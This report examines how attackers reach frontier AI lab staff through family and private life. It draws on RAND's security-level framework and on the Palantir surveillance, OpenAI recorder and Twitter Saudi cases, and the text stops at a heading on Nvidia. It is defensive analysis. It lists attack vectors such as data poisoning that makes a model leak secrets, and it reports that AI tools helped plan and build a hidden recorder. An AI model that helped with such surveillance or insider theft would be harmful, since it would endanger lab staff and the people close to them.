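# Social engineering through relatives and personal lives of frontier lab staff

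## What frontier lab staff can reach, and how private life leads to it

Social engineering means getting access by deceiving, befriending, bribing or pressuring a person instead of only attacking a machine. In relational targeting, the attacker goes through a relative, partner or close contact to reach the person of interest. For example, someone who wants an engineer's login may start with the engineer's partner, a parent who lives abroad or an old friend.

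Frontier labs are the companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Some of their employees have access to things that rivals, criminals and foreign governments would pay a lot for. These employees also have private phones, shared home computers and families, mostly outside the employer's control.

### What there is to take, and who can reach it

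Most public discussion concerns the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. To run a stolen model, a thief would need the weights and the model's architecture, the structure it had before training, but might be able to infer the architecture from the weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the research organization RAND (2024), focuses on the weights because a thief who copies them gets the result of everything spent on building the model. The report estimates that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a stolen model would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

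Stealing a model also removes the developer's safeguards. Sella Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, told interviewer Luisa Rodriguez in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* that a lab can monitor how customers use a model on its own servers, but not how a thief uses a copy. If the lab has trained the model to refuse certain requests, the thief can train it to stop refusing.

Most work with a model consists of sending it inputs and reading its outputs, so a lab can have staff do it through an interface that makes the weights difficult to copy. The lab can then limit direct access to the infrastructure engineers who run storage and servers, some of the researchers who train models, and the administrators who grant permissions, including security staff. The 32 experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how far to reduce access. Some held that weights cannot be secure unless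 a lab cuts the number of authorized people to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or not worth the drawbacks.

Training infrastructure is the computing clusters, code and accounts a lab uses to train its models. Researchers use it every day and infrastructure engineers maintain it, which means many more people have some access to it than have permission to copy weights. An intruder could look for source code or saved copies of a half-trained model, or could tamper with the training data. Nevo describes the software in this field as unusually insecure. It depends on many outside components, and the documentation for some key tools warns against using them in a secure environment.

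Research know-how is spread even more widely, among the researchers who invent a technique, the engineers who implement it and the executives who decide what to do with it. An executive's assistant has no reason to access the weights, but may well read the executive's mail and calendar and handle the slides for the board, and so may learn of plans for a training run or a partnership before most researchers do. Job titles are only a rough guide to who can reach what, since each company divides access differently.

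### RAND's list of attacks and its two scales

RAND's 2024 report lists 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at a model's weights, in nine categories. Four of the categories cover ordinary hacking: running unauthorized code, abusing existing credentials, undermining the access control system, and bypassing the main security system. A fifth covers attacks specific to AI, such as reconstructing a model from its answers. The remaining four are unexpected access to data or networks (such as wiretaps), physical access, supply chain attacks, and human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion and placing agents as job candidates. RAND found evidence of real-world use for the large majority of the 38.

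RAND's categories describe techniques, and attacks through an employee's private life fall under several of them. RAND classifies social engineering as abuse of credentials and threats against an employee's family as extortion. A burglary at an employee's house counts as physical access, as does a visit from a fake plumber or a one-night stand.

RAND ranked attackers by the resources behind a single operation, in five levels of operational capacity (OC1 to OC5), to show which attacks a lab should expect from each. It then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each meant to withstand attackers at the OC level with the same number.

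| Attacker | Rough resources for one operation | Some defences at the matching security level |
|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs, basic staff training |
| OC2: professional opportunist | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; hardware security keys for sensitive actions |
| OC3: crime syndicate or insider | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with less money but real access | Interfaces that resist copying, an insider-threat programme, approval by more than one person for sensitive actions |
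| OC4: standard operation by a leading state service | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state powers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, occasional integrity tests of employees |
| OC5: top-priority operation by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network, personal protection for executives and people who handle sensitive material |

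The levels are cumulative, and RAND offers them as a rough calibration tool, not a standard. RAND's wording is weaker for the higher levels. It says an SL3 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, but for SL5 it says only that someone could plausibly claim this. In 2024 it judged that SL5 was not yet achievable.

RAND explicitly excludes insiders from the threat model for SL2 and includes them only from SL3. Insiders are people with legitimate access who misuse it willingly or under pressure, such as an employee who gives in to a threat against a relative. A thief who uses an employee's stolen session also looks like an insider in the lab's systems. A lab could therefore meet every requirement of SL2 and still have few defenses designed for relational targeting.

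RAND observes that even minor criminals can find out where someone lives and threaten violence, yet in its overview of the levels, personal protection for staff first appears at SL5. Ranking attackers by money and expertise works well for software exploits, which are expensive, but less well for intimidation, which can be cheap.

### Know-how cannot be locked up like a file

Two years later, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applied the same scales to a different asset, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. These matter a good deal because better methods halved the computing power a language model needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

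A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, and a lab can keep them on a few guarded servers. An algorithmic insight may be a few lines of code, and it exists at once in source code, documents, chat messages, whiteboards and the memory of everyone who worked on it. Even the attention mechanism, which is behind nearly all current language models, is a compact idea, and experts at RAND's workshop pointed out that a similar idea could get out through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

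The report lists 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories and counts six of them as new:

- watching or listening from outside a building
- hidden devices inside it
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- elicitation, which is drawing out secrets in a seemingly innocent conversation
- what former employees carry away in their heads
- poisoned training data that makes a model leak secrets later

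Seduction also has its own entry, whereas the 2024 report only mentioned attackers who make contact through someone of the sex the target prefers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think seduction is well suited to targeting AI researchers because their community is small and meets at conferences and social events.

A thief who steals know-how rather than weights gets no working model but can train better ones. For example, someone who had obtained the method of training models on human ratings of their answers before its inventors published it could have improved every model they trained from then on. Only someone with enough computing power, data and engineers can use such a secret directly, but a thief without these resources can sell it to someone who has them.

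The workshop participants treated human intelligence as the most serious kind of threat to know-how. This is expert opinion rather than a count of incidents, and only three of the study's twenty participants had expertise in human-intelligence attacks. The experts RAND consulted in 2024 also agreed that insiders were a serious danger, but they gave widely varying estimates of how feasible the various human-intelligence attacks were.

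The higher levels of protection make uncomfortable demands on defenders. At the third level, a lab bans personal devices from AI research and screens new hires. At the fourth, staff with access to the most sensitive insights must disclose any relationship that could create a conflict or a risk of coercion, and people may work remotely only from approved fixed locations. The fifth level bans remote work on insights, restricts travel and may require people to live on site. The experts mostly agreed that such measures are protective but very burdensome, and disagreed about whether a given company's secrets justify them.

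### Five routes through private life

Since RAND's categories cut across private life, it is more useful for the defence of staff to sort attacks by the part of a person's life they pass through. There are five such routes:

- Watching and profiling: the attacker gathers facts about an employee's home, habits, relatives and troubles, from public traces or by observation.
- Personal accounts and devices: the attacker gets into a private phone, home computer or online account, whether it belongs to the employee or to someone in the household.
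- Intimate or friendly relationships: the attacker becomes, or recruits, a lover or friend whom the employee trusts.
- Offers that benefit the family: the attacker holds out money, a job or some other advantage to the employee or a relative in return for help.
- Threats against relatives: the attacker makes the safety or freedom of someone the employee loves depend on the employee's cooperation.

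An attack may use several of these in turn, and profiling tends to come first. According to RAND, human-intelligence operations often begin by searching for people who have access and are vulnerable or influential in some way. Personal devices can matter even if they hold no work files. Researchers showed in 2023 that malware on a phone can, in some circumstances, work out a password from the sound of someone typing it on a nearby computer.

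RAND argues that offers and friendships succeed more often than people imagine because the attacker need not reveal who is asking. An employee who would never help a foreign intelligence service might help a supposed campaigner for openness, or accept a fee to try out a "demo product" without seeing it as a bribe. Loyalty to the company is a weak defence if the request doesn't seem disloyal. Attackers can also use threats, though these are harder to disguise. RAND cites the accusation that Russia forced Ukrainian intelligence officers to spy by threatening to kill their families.

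### Four questions to ask of a case

Published cases of these attacks come from very different organizations, and an attack on a bank or a phone company may have little relevance to a frontier lab. Readers can compare the cases by asking four questions about each one.

Criminals who steal passwords by the million may get a lab employee's by accident and never notice, but an attacker who has singled out that employee will keep trying and will know what to look for.

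Could the attacker reach staff outside work, such as at home, on a private phone or through relatives, where the employer does little or no monitoring?

An approach counts as successful here if the employee or relative did what the attacker wanted, or if the attacker got into the device or account. Many reports describe only attempts.

What could that one person's access then yield? The answer depends on the employer's systems much more than on the employee's character.

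Three alarming answers can be followed by a modest one because an attack on a person is usually one step in a longer attack. When RAND's experts rated how feasible an attack was, they counted it as a success if it directly helped the attacker towards the weights, even if several further steps remained. They also assumed a victim with the defences of an average technology company, roughly SL1. A high score for social engineering therefore doesn't estimate how often it would end in stolen weights at a well-defended lab.

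Suppose a thief sends a false message to a researcher's husband, gets into the family computer and finds the researcher's work passwords there. At a lab that meets SL2, no laptop holds the weights, and sensitive actions with them require a physical security key that the thief does not have. At SL3, the interface also resists copying even by authorized users, and a colleague may have to approve the request. Moving terabytes out of the building takes time, and monitoring systems may detect it. If the lab has none of these protections, or has forgotten a copy of the weights somewhere less guarded, the same passwords could be far more useful to the thief.

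Stealing know-how takes fewer steps. If the researcher kept notes on an unpublished training method on that family computer, the thief already has them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that a single knowledgeable employee can be all a thief needs to steal an insight. Their main remedy is compartmentalization, in which a lab divides its secrets among separate groups so that no one person can give them all away, whether willingly or under pressure.

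## The surveillance of Palantir employees and their families in 2026

On 17 November 2026 a federal grand jury in California indicted Igor D'iu, a 25-year-old Russian, for acting as an agent of Moscow and stalking employees of a technology and defence company in Palo Alto. The Justice Department did not name the company, but people familiar with the matter told several news organizations that it was Palantir Technologies, whose data-analysis software Ukraine uses in its war with Russia. D'iu pleaded not guilty on 24 November, and no court has yet tested the allegations. If they are true, a foreign state paid for several months of watching and profiling, the first of the five routes through private life. The alleged profiles covered both employees and their relatives.

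### What prosecutors allege

Unidentified people recruited D'iu on Telegram, Quinn reported in *U.S. indicts alleged Russian agent for spying on Silicon Valley defense firm* (2026). They told him he was working for "the Motherland" and that Palantir was supplying weapons used against Russia. He had no obvious background in espionage. His recent jobs in Russia were in fitness clubs, tattoo parlours and transport, according to The Insider's *Russian national arrested in California over surveillance of Palantir employees* (2026).

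In June 2026 D'iu travelled from Istanbul to Mexico City, and in July he crossed the border illegally into Texas. He bought laptops, phones, wireless networking equipment and remote-access software on his handlers' instructions. *Russian charged with spying on Palantir employees for Moscow* (2026), by the journalist Alexander Martin, gives the fullest account of the court papers and puts D'iu's pay at three cash sums of $15,000. He collected the money from couriers, who checked the serial number of a dollar bill to make sure they had the right man. Britain's National Crime Agency has found couriers for Russian money-laundering networks using the same check.

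His first assignments were near the office. Prosecutors say he went to two cafés a short walk away, picked out Palantir employees and photographed their laptop screens. He also carried a laptop and Wi-Fi equipment that his handlers could control remotely to "collect data from any Company employees in range". The assignments lasted from a few minutes to three hours. Once, he left the laptop at a chosen spot in the middle of the night and went back for it later.

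The work then moved to employees' homes. In August D'iu searched online for several home addresses, including a senior executive's. His handlers sent him "target packages", profiles of particular employees that listed their home addresses, careers and relatives and assessed their "strengths and weaknesses". One of his tasks was to pose as a food delivery driver and knock on doors to find out who lived there. Investigators say that all four addresses in the handlers' messages belonged to company employees.

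A list of a person's relatives and weaknesses would be useful for recruiting or pressuring that person, but it isn't needed to photograph a laptop screen. The published allegations include no attempt to recruit an employee and no approach to a relative, unless a relative answered the door.

On 3 September D'iu followed a Palantir employee for nearly 30 miles as she drove from the office towards San Francisco. According to *Russian National Indicted in Alleged Spy Operation Targeting Palo Alto Tech Workers* (Maxwell, 2026), she took back roads and made irregular turns to lose him, and he made illegal turns and ran a red light to keep up. He gave up the chase after she called 911 and drove to a police station.

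### How the police and the FBI found him

The 911 call started the investigation. Palantir gave the police security footage that showed D'iu's rented car outside its office on the preceding days, and possibly two earlier attempts to follow other employees. The police then reached him through the driving licence he had shown to rent the car. He told them he had followed the woman because he wanted to ask her on a date.

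After the police visit, D'iu changed cars, bought a new SIM card and left for Reno, Nevada, on his handlers' orders. Several weeks later he was back in the Bay Area and had resumed the surveillance. The FBI traced him partly through accounts in his own name, which contained searches for the company, employees' home addresses and ways to avoid US border checkpoints. It also intercepted forged identity documents that his handlers had arranged to ship to him from Kyrgyzstan.

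In October agents searched his home in East Palo Alto. They found $18,035 in cash, two laptops, two iPhones, Wi-Fi equipment and detailed profiles of at least three employees. A notebook held ten handwritten addresses, at least five of which were linked to employees' homes, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *DOJ charges Russia for acting as foreign agent*.

A trained officer would probably not have rented the car with his own licence or searched for his targets from accounts in his own name. The arrest is therefore weak evidence that the police would catch a more careful person doing the same work. But some of what helped the police did not depend on his mistakes. The woman noticed that he was following her and went to the police instead of going home, which would have shown him where she lived. NBC News found that an employee also noticed D'iu behaving oddly and reported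 it, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Russian agent charged in US with surveilling Palantir staff over Ukraine war*. It is not clear whether the employee and the woman were the same person.

The company had footage of what may have been two earlier attempts, but apparently nobody connected them until after the chase. A man who follows a woman in his car and then talks about a date looks like an ordinary stalker to a local police officer. The employer knows more about what she works on and can check whether anyone has bothered her colleagues, but only if staff report incidents that happen outside the office, including ones that seem personal or trivial.

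### What remains open

Prosecutors have not said whether the Wi-Fi equipment collected any employee data. A person familiar with Palantir's thinking told Reuters that the attempted breach was unsuccessful, though someone close to the company would be expected to say so. *Россиянин Дью не признал вину в суде в США* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, cites Bloomberg as reporting that no confidential Palantir information had leaked. Still, the Justice Department has published some of D'iu's photographs of laptop screens, so he seems to have obtained something, although the photographs may have been worthless.

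The handlers' identity and ultimate aim are also unclear. Roman Rozhavsky, an assistant director of the FBI, says the Russian government "recruited, directed, and funded" D'iu. Craig Missakian, the US Attorney in San Francisco, called the operation an effort "to target and harass" the staff because their company had helped Ukraine. Harassment can succeed without stolen data, so both officials could be right even if the handlers learned very little.

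D'iu remains in custody, and his next hearing is on 17 December 2026. He faces up to 21 years in prison and $850,000 in fines if a jury convicts him on all four counts: conspiracy to act as a foreign agent, acting as one without notifying the Attorney General, interstate stalking and identity document fraud.

### Disposable agents

The FBI considers the case consistent with the Russian services' growing reliance on criminals and other "disposable agents". These are people an intelligence service recruits, often online, for a few tasks and is willing to lose. They usually know little about who employs them, so they can't reveal much if the police arrest them.

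The practice is better known from Europe. Western officials told the Financial Times that it grew after European countries expelled hundreds of Russian intelligence officers working under diplomatic cover, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Uses Ex-Wagner Operatives to Recruit 'Disposable' Saboteurs in Europe* (2026). Since the invasion of Ukraine, the Associated Press has tracked more than 150 incidents, including arson, sabotage and vandalism, that Western officials link to Moscow. Some of the people involved did not know they were working for Russia, according to its report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Poland's security service believes that Moscow is moving from individual recruits to professional networks.

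Most of these cases concern sabotage, but D'iu's involved following the staff of a software company in California. NBC News described it as the first known case since the war began of a Russian spy working inside the United States against an American technology company. *How money drives Russia's sabotage campaign in Europe* (2026), a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that disposable agents work for money and not out of ideology, though D'iu's handlers seem to have offered both.

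Kinga Redlowska, a co-author of RUSI's research, says in *Russia's 'disposable' saboteurs spread chaos across Europe* (2026) that even a failed attack can serve Russia's purposes, because it frightens people and takes up security services' time. The same could be true of a failed attempt to spy on a company's staff.

The handlers are known to have paid D'iu $45,000. Travel, equipment and forged papers cost extra, but the total was probably within RAND's range for a crime syndicate and far below what a leading state's standard operation may cost. A lab that followed RAND's levels literally would leave personal protection for staff until SL5, so it would do nothing about surveillance of an engineer's home until it had built a completely isolated network.

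### What applies to AI labs

In May 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry said that Palantir's technology was supporting strikes deep inside Russia, and The Insider suggests that this may have made the company a target for Russia. A government at war may want to frighten the people who build its enemy's software, but someone trying to copy model weights would avoid a car chase because it would alert the lab. A similar operation against a lab could therefore be much quieter and harder to notice. If an army uses a lab's models in combat, the lab's staff may attract both kinds of attacker.

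The case is therefore weak evidence of how often foreign services watch the staff of AI labs. Reuters' source thought Russia had probably targeted other technology and defence companies too, but that is one person's opinion. The methods apply more readily to AI labs, because lab employees also work in cafés and drive home from known offices, and an attacker can build the same sort of profile of them.

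At a lab, a photograph of a screen could not capture terabytes of weights, but it might capture a few lines of code or a message about an unpublished training method. Wi-Fi equipment near an office would collect less if employees' laptops encrypted all their traffic and did not join unknown networks. A lab can prevent much of this cheaply by keeping sensitive work out of cafés and fitting laptops with privacy screens. The profiles are harder to deal with because most of the information in them was never under the lab's control.

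### Where addresses and relatives' names come from

Companies called data brokers collect and sell much of this information, usually without dealing directly with the people it describes. People-search sites are data brokers that let anyone look up a person by name. According to Consumer Reports, they draw on public records, commercial data and social media. A typical entry gives current and past addresses, phone numbers and likely relatives.

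In the United States, local property records generally show who owns a house, so a home in the employee's name is easy to trace. Social media can also identify relatives, for example when a cousin names everyone in a wedding photograph. Intelligence services may also hold stolen data, such as the US government background-check files that name applicants' relatives.

Several companies offer to remove people from these sites for a fee. *Data Defense*, a 2024 Consumer Reports study conducted with the digital safety company Tall Poppy, tested services costing between $19.99 and $249 a year. Researchers recruited 32 volunteers, signed 28 up for a service and sent removal requests by hand for the other four. They then checked 13 people-search sites after a week, a month and four months.

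At the start, the researchers found 332 instances of information about the 28 subscribers. Only about a third were gone after four months, according to results quoted in Schneier's *People-Search Site Removal Services Largely Ineffective* (2024), and every participant still appeared on at least some of the sites. Manual requests removed slightly more, and faster, but took a lot of time to make. Two services, EasyOptOuts and Optery, did better than the others. Yael Grauer, who worked on the study, told Marketplace (2024) that the team had not given the services all the information they asked for, so the results may understate how well they can work. Four people are also too few for a precise comparison.

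*Measuring the Accuracy and Effectiveness of PII Removal Services* (2025), a larger academic study, came to a similar conclusion. Participants bought subscriptions to four services. The services removed a little under half of the records they found, and most of those records were not about the subscriber. A long list of "removed" entries may therefore be a poor measure of how exposed a person still is.

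Under California's Delete Act of 2023, a resident can file one free deletion request on a state platform that applies to every data broker registered with the state, instead of asking each broker separately. The platform opened in January 2026, and since August brokers have had to collect new requests at least every 45 days and delete the data. The law does not cover information from public government records, such as property records. Only Californians can use the platform, so a San Francisco engineer's parents cannot file a request if they live in Ohio. Brokers have had to process requests for only four months, so it is too early to judge how much the law helps.

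Removing personal data can make an attacker's work harder, though it cannot recall a profile already compiled or stop anyone from following an employee home. D'iu's handlers wanted someone to knock on doors and confirm the addresses, which suggests they did not fully trust their data. On each visit, a resident or neighbour could have noticed him, or a doorbell camera could have recorded him. With older and patchier data, an attacker has to make more such visits or risk watching the wrong house.

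A company that pays to remove its employees' home addresses from data brokers' listings should cover every adult in the household, because an engineer's address can still be found through her husband's entry after hers is gone. It should also repeat the checks, since brokers can acquire the same information again.

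## The OpenAI recording-device case and the earlier Twitter case

D'iu was a stranger who allegedly followed employees home, whereas in the OpenAI and Twitter cases prosecutors accused the employees themselves. Powerful Saudis had offered one of the two best-documented employees a job in Riyadh and the other money and a luxury watch. Relatives of both men also appear in the facts, but the evidence is far too weak to show that either man was pressured through his family.

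### A recorder behind the television

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a small audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had hidden it in toilet paper about two days earlier, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). On 9 October, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer who had joined the company in July 2025. OpenAI then fired him. He is charged under the federal Wiretap Act with one count of using or trying to use a device to intercept spoken communications, which carries up to five years in prison.

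Executives used the room for leadership meetings and for briefing government officials and business partners. Only they and their assistants could book it. *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the FBI believes Alfozan chose the room with the help of one of OpenAI's internal AI tools, a "productivity agent". Around mid-August, he allegedly asked it which rooms held six or more people, which ones hosted high-level meetings, and where external partners usually met.

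Cameras elsewhere in the building placed him near the room on ten days in September, including more than four hours on the 28th, the day someone compiled the recorder's software. OpenAI had no camera in the room itself then, but it had installed one by 5 October, when the camera filmed a man looking behind the television. Prosecutors identify the man as Alfozan. The same day, he left a bag in a printer room. Security staff searched it, found his wallet, his ID and a second recording board, and removed the board. After collecting the bag, he sent the company a list of "stolen" items that included cash and headphones but no recording board.

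Ortutay and Marcelo (2026) reported in *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly* that OpenAI called the recorder sophisticated and said it was designed to evade detection. But the hardware was a thumb-sized circuit board that anyone can buy, and the FBI says a chatbot helped with the rest. RAND's 2026 list of ways to steal know-how includes hidden devices, and an amateur who already had a staff pass could have built and planted this one.

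It is less clear what the recorder picked up, because OpenAI copied its memory card but could not recover or decrypt any of the files. Prosecutors later said they found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's personal computer. Dozens of these were allegedly recordings of conversations at OpenAI throughout September, many about possible trade secrets. If the dates are right, some of the recordings are older than the device behind the television, so he must have made them another way. Prosecutors also say he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential documents, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*.

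In October OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. Executives' conversations could still help a competitor, since they may reveal which research directions a lab is backing and which it has given up.

### His wife's account and the family's tickets

Between 24 and 30 September, the requests for help building a recorder came from a chatbot account linked to Alfozan's wife. Investigators attribute them to him because the account referred to his own and shared technical identifiers and internet addresses with it. The complaint does not charge her. A man might use his wife's account to keep his name out of the records, or because she was already logged in on the family computer. Neither explanation would mean that she knew about the recorder or that anyone had reached him through her.

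Most details of the Saudi connection come from a memo that prosecutors filed on 18 October to keep Alfozan in jail. According to ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026), the memo describes frequent WhatsApp messages with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family in 2025 and 2026, the latest on 5 October. The royal wanted Alfozan to join a new AI initiative in Saudi Arabia. "Saudi needs you more," the royal wrote in May, comparing the kingdom with the United States. Alfozan replied "100", which prosecutors take as agreement. He had said he would not leave OpenAI until his stock vested.

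Investigators found a note titled "Riyadh tasks", last edited on 13 September. It listed finding an apartment, a job for his wife and a Saudi passport for his infant son.

The family had one-way tickets to Riyadh for 12 October, three days after the arrest. Prosecutors said Alfozan had been "mere days" from absconding. His lawyers said he bought the tickets more than two weeks before the alleged installation, and that the couple planned to spend his roughly two months of paternity leave in Saudi Arabia.

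His wife and son left the United States the day after his arrest. Prosecutors say a Saudi military official booked and paid for their one-way tickets, which were in business class according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026). The defence said his wife was willing to return and had a visitor visa valid until 2033.

The official allegedly paid for that flight after the arrest, so the tickets themselves cannot have persuaded Alfozan to plant a recorder that OpenAI had found ten days earlier. The official may have been keeping an earlier promise, moving potential witnesses out of the FBI's reach, or simply helping a citizen's wife and baby after his arrest. The public evidence does not show which explanation is correct.

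The "Riyadh tasks" list is also ambiguous, because anyone moving home with a family might write one. The job offer matters more because it came before the recorder, and a man about to join a new AI venture would have had a use for OpenAI's plans. But recruiting engineers is legal, and the messages quoted in press reports contain a job offer but no request for information.

### Detention, release and a motion to revoke it

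In a filing quoted in Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026), prosecutors wrote that Alfozan may have wanted to improve his own business prospects, to help a foreign government, or both. The complaint does not allege spying, although Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, responded to the arrest with a statement about "foreign threats" to American intellectual property. CNBC has since described Alfozan as a venture partner in a Saudi venture capital firm, which fits the business motive at least as well as the political one.

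On 19 October Magistrate Judge Alex Tse ordered Alfozan held. The defence had pointed to his 15 years in the United States, his permanent residence since 2020 and a citizenship interview due in November, and offered about $1 million, nearly everything he owned, as security. Tse doubted that this would keep him in the country if the Saudi government could pay him back. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles had offered to cover the entire bond, which counted against Alfozan. Tse asked whether it would do so even at $10 million. He compared the offer to "a blank check", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*.

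Five weeks later Tse changed his mind. The defence had filed a new motion saying prosecutors admitted they had "found no new evidence" that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) quotes that wording from CNBC. Prosecutors answered that the defence was wrong to presume the investigation was complete, and cited the audio files.

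Both sides could be right, because recordings of confidential conversations may show what someone captured without showing that he meant to sell it or give it to a government. On 24 November, Tse said there was "no spy story" before him and set bond at $1 million. AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026) reports that Alfozan was to pay half and three long-standing friends were to guarantee the rest. He has to wear an ankle monitor and stay in Northern California.

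The next day prosecutors asked the court to revoke his release. They argued that his Saudi ties gave him as much reason to flee as before, and the court scheduled a hearing for 3 December, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026). Jury selection is due to begin on 20 January 2027.

All these rulings concern whether he would come back for trial. A wife and son abroad and a government willing to pay are relevant to that question, but they do little to explain why anyone put a recorder behind a television.

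### Twitter, 2014–15

The Twitter case has a clearer record because one defendant went to trial. In December 2014 Ahmad Abouammo, who managed the company's media partnerships in the Middle East, met a senior Saudi official in London. The official wanted to discuss @Mujtahidd, an anonymous account critical of the royal family, according to Courthouse News' *Trial of ex-Twitter employee accused of spying for Saudi Arabia opens*. He also gave Abouammo a luxury watch, which Abouammo later listed for sale at $42,000. After the meeting Abouammo began looking up private information about critics' accounts, including the email address and phone number behind @Mujtahidd.

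Abouammo travelled to Lebanon in February 2015. A new bank account there, in his father's name, soon received $100,000 from the official. Abouammo had access to the account and moved the money to the United States in small transfers with false descriptions. After he left Twitter in May 2015, another $100,000 arrived in Lebanon with a note apologizing for the delay, and Abouammo asked whether the official wanted any more information from Twitter, according to the Department of Justice.

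Ali Alzabarah, a Saudi engineer, helped keep Twitter's site running and had no need to look at users' personal details. Prosecutors say that Ahmed Almutairi, who ran a Saudi marketing company, put him in touch with the same official, whom Alzabarah met in Washington in May 2015. Within about a week, Alzabarah allegedly started looking up users, and by November he had accessed the data of more than 6,000. Saudi police had already asked Twitter for details about some of them. The data included email addresses, phone numbers and internet addresses, which can be enough to identify and locate an anonymous critic.

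Twitter confronted Alzabarah in early December 2015 and put him on leave. The next day he flew to Saudi Arabia with his wife and daughter. The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2020) charged all three men with acting as foreign agents, but Alzabarah and Almutairi have never stood trial, so the allegations against them remain untested in court.

At Abouammo's trial, the jury had to decide whether he had helped the Saudi government find its critics or had only cultivated business relationships, which was part of his job. In August 2022 it convicted him on six of eleven counts, including acting as a foreign agent, money laundering and falsifying a record. The falsification charge concerned a false invoice he gave FBI agents to explain one of the payments when they interviewed him at his home in Seattle in October 2018.

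The judge sentenced Abouammo to three and a half years in prison. In December 2024 a federal appeals court upheld his convictions but ordered a new sentencing, which the court scheduled for June 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*. He took his case to the Supreme Court, which agreed in December 2025 to consider whether prosecutors could try the falsification charge in San Francisco when he had produced the invoice in Seattle. That question did not concern the evidence that he had taken money for user data.

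### Benefits for relatives and payments through them

An offer can involve an employee's family in different ways. In the Twitter case, the account was in the name of Abouammo's father, which distanced the money from Abouammo's own finances. Prosecutors did not charge the father, and someone can use a parent's account this way without threatening or even deceiving the parent. In the OpenAI case, a move to Riyadh might have brought Alfozan's wife a job and his son a passport. These benefits were part of an offer only if the royal promised to arrange them, not if Alfozan meant to do so himself.

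To show that someone had used a relative to obtain an employee's help, an investigator would need evidence linking what happened to the relative with what the employee did. A message might make a job for the wife depend on information from the husband, or a benefit might arrive shortly before the employee did something unusual. In Abouammo's case, similar evidence links the money to his help. The watch came before the searches, the payments followed, and he replied to one of them by asking about further information. The published evidence against Alfozan includes nothing comparable. The public record doesn't contain a threat against a relative in either case.

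The two prosecutions, both involving Saudi Arabia, show how ordinary an offer can look at first. Abouammo's job was to deal with prominent people in the region, so a meeting with an official looked like work. Recruiters in the Gulf were contacting other AI engineers besides Alfozan. RAND's point that an approach works better when it does not seem disloyal applies to both cases. Two cases involving the same country are not enough for a lab to estimate how common such offers are.

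It also means that a lab would learn little by suspecting every employee who has relatives abroad and a job offer from home. Many of its engineers fit that description and have done nothing wrong. They might also stop mentioning such offers, and then the lab wouldn't hear about the rare one that comes with a request for information. The lab would do better to ask staff to report any such request, and any gift or favour to them or a relative from someone with an interest in its work, and to promise that reporting won't count against them. Governments already require people with security clearances to report many foreign contacts.

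### What the companies noticed and missed

Gift rules depend heavily on recipients reporting what they receive, and Abouammo didn't tell Twitter about the watch or the payments. An employer also has no way to see a bank account in Lebanon under a father's name. Twitter did have records of the accounts Alzabarah accessed, which investigators later counted, but nobody at the company acted on them for about six months. The New York Times reported in 2018 that Twitter learned of the problem only after Western intelligence officials warned it about him. Two basic controls would have made the searches much harder: denying engineers access to personal data they don't need, and alerting a second person when someone looks up thousands of users.

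OpenAI did better, though partly by luck. Its staff found the recorder within about two days, but it is not publicly known whether they were doing a regular sweep or happened to look behind the television. The search of the bag depended on Alfozan leaving it in a printer room. Corridor cameras and the internal tool's logs helped investigators afterwards but did not prevent anything. An alert for the questions about rooms would probably have been useless, since any new employee might ask which ones seat six. The booking rule evidently did not keep him out of an empty room. If he did record conversations throughout September, OpenAI missed it for weeks.

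Requiring two people to approve access to model weights does not stop a microphone from recording a meeting. It would have been cheap to lock executive rooms between meetings, check them regularly and disable unused ports on televisions.

The companies also handled their suspects differently. Twitter confronted Alzabarah before any arrest, and he had left the country by the next day. OpenAI went to the FBI, put a camera in the room and kept Alfozan employed until agents arrested him, three days before he was due to fly. Waiting allowed OpenAI to record footage that is now central to the case, but it also meant that a suspected insider kept his staff pass for more than a week after the company found the recorder. A lab that waits should quietly restrict the suspect's access in the meantime.

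## The Nvidia affair and romantic approaches by intelligence services

Intelligence services have long used love affairs to get close to people who know secrets. Claims that a particular affair was part of a spying operation are hard to check when they rest on unnamed officials describing intelligence that the government has not released.

### Alice Huang and Megaspeed

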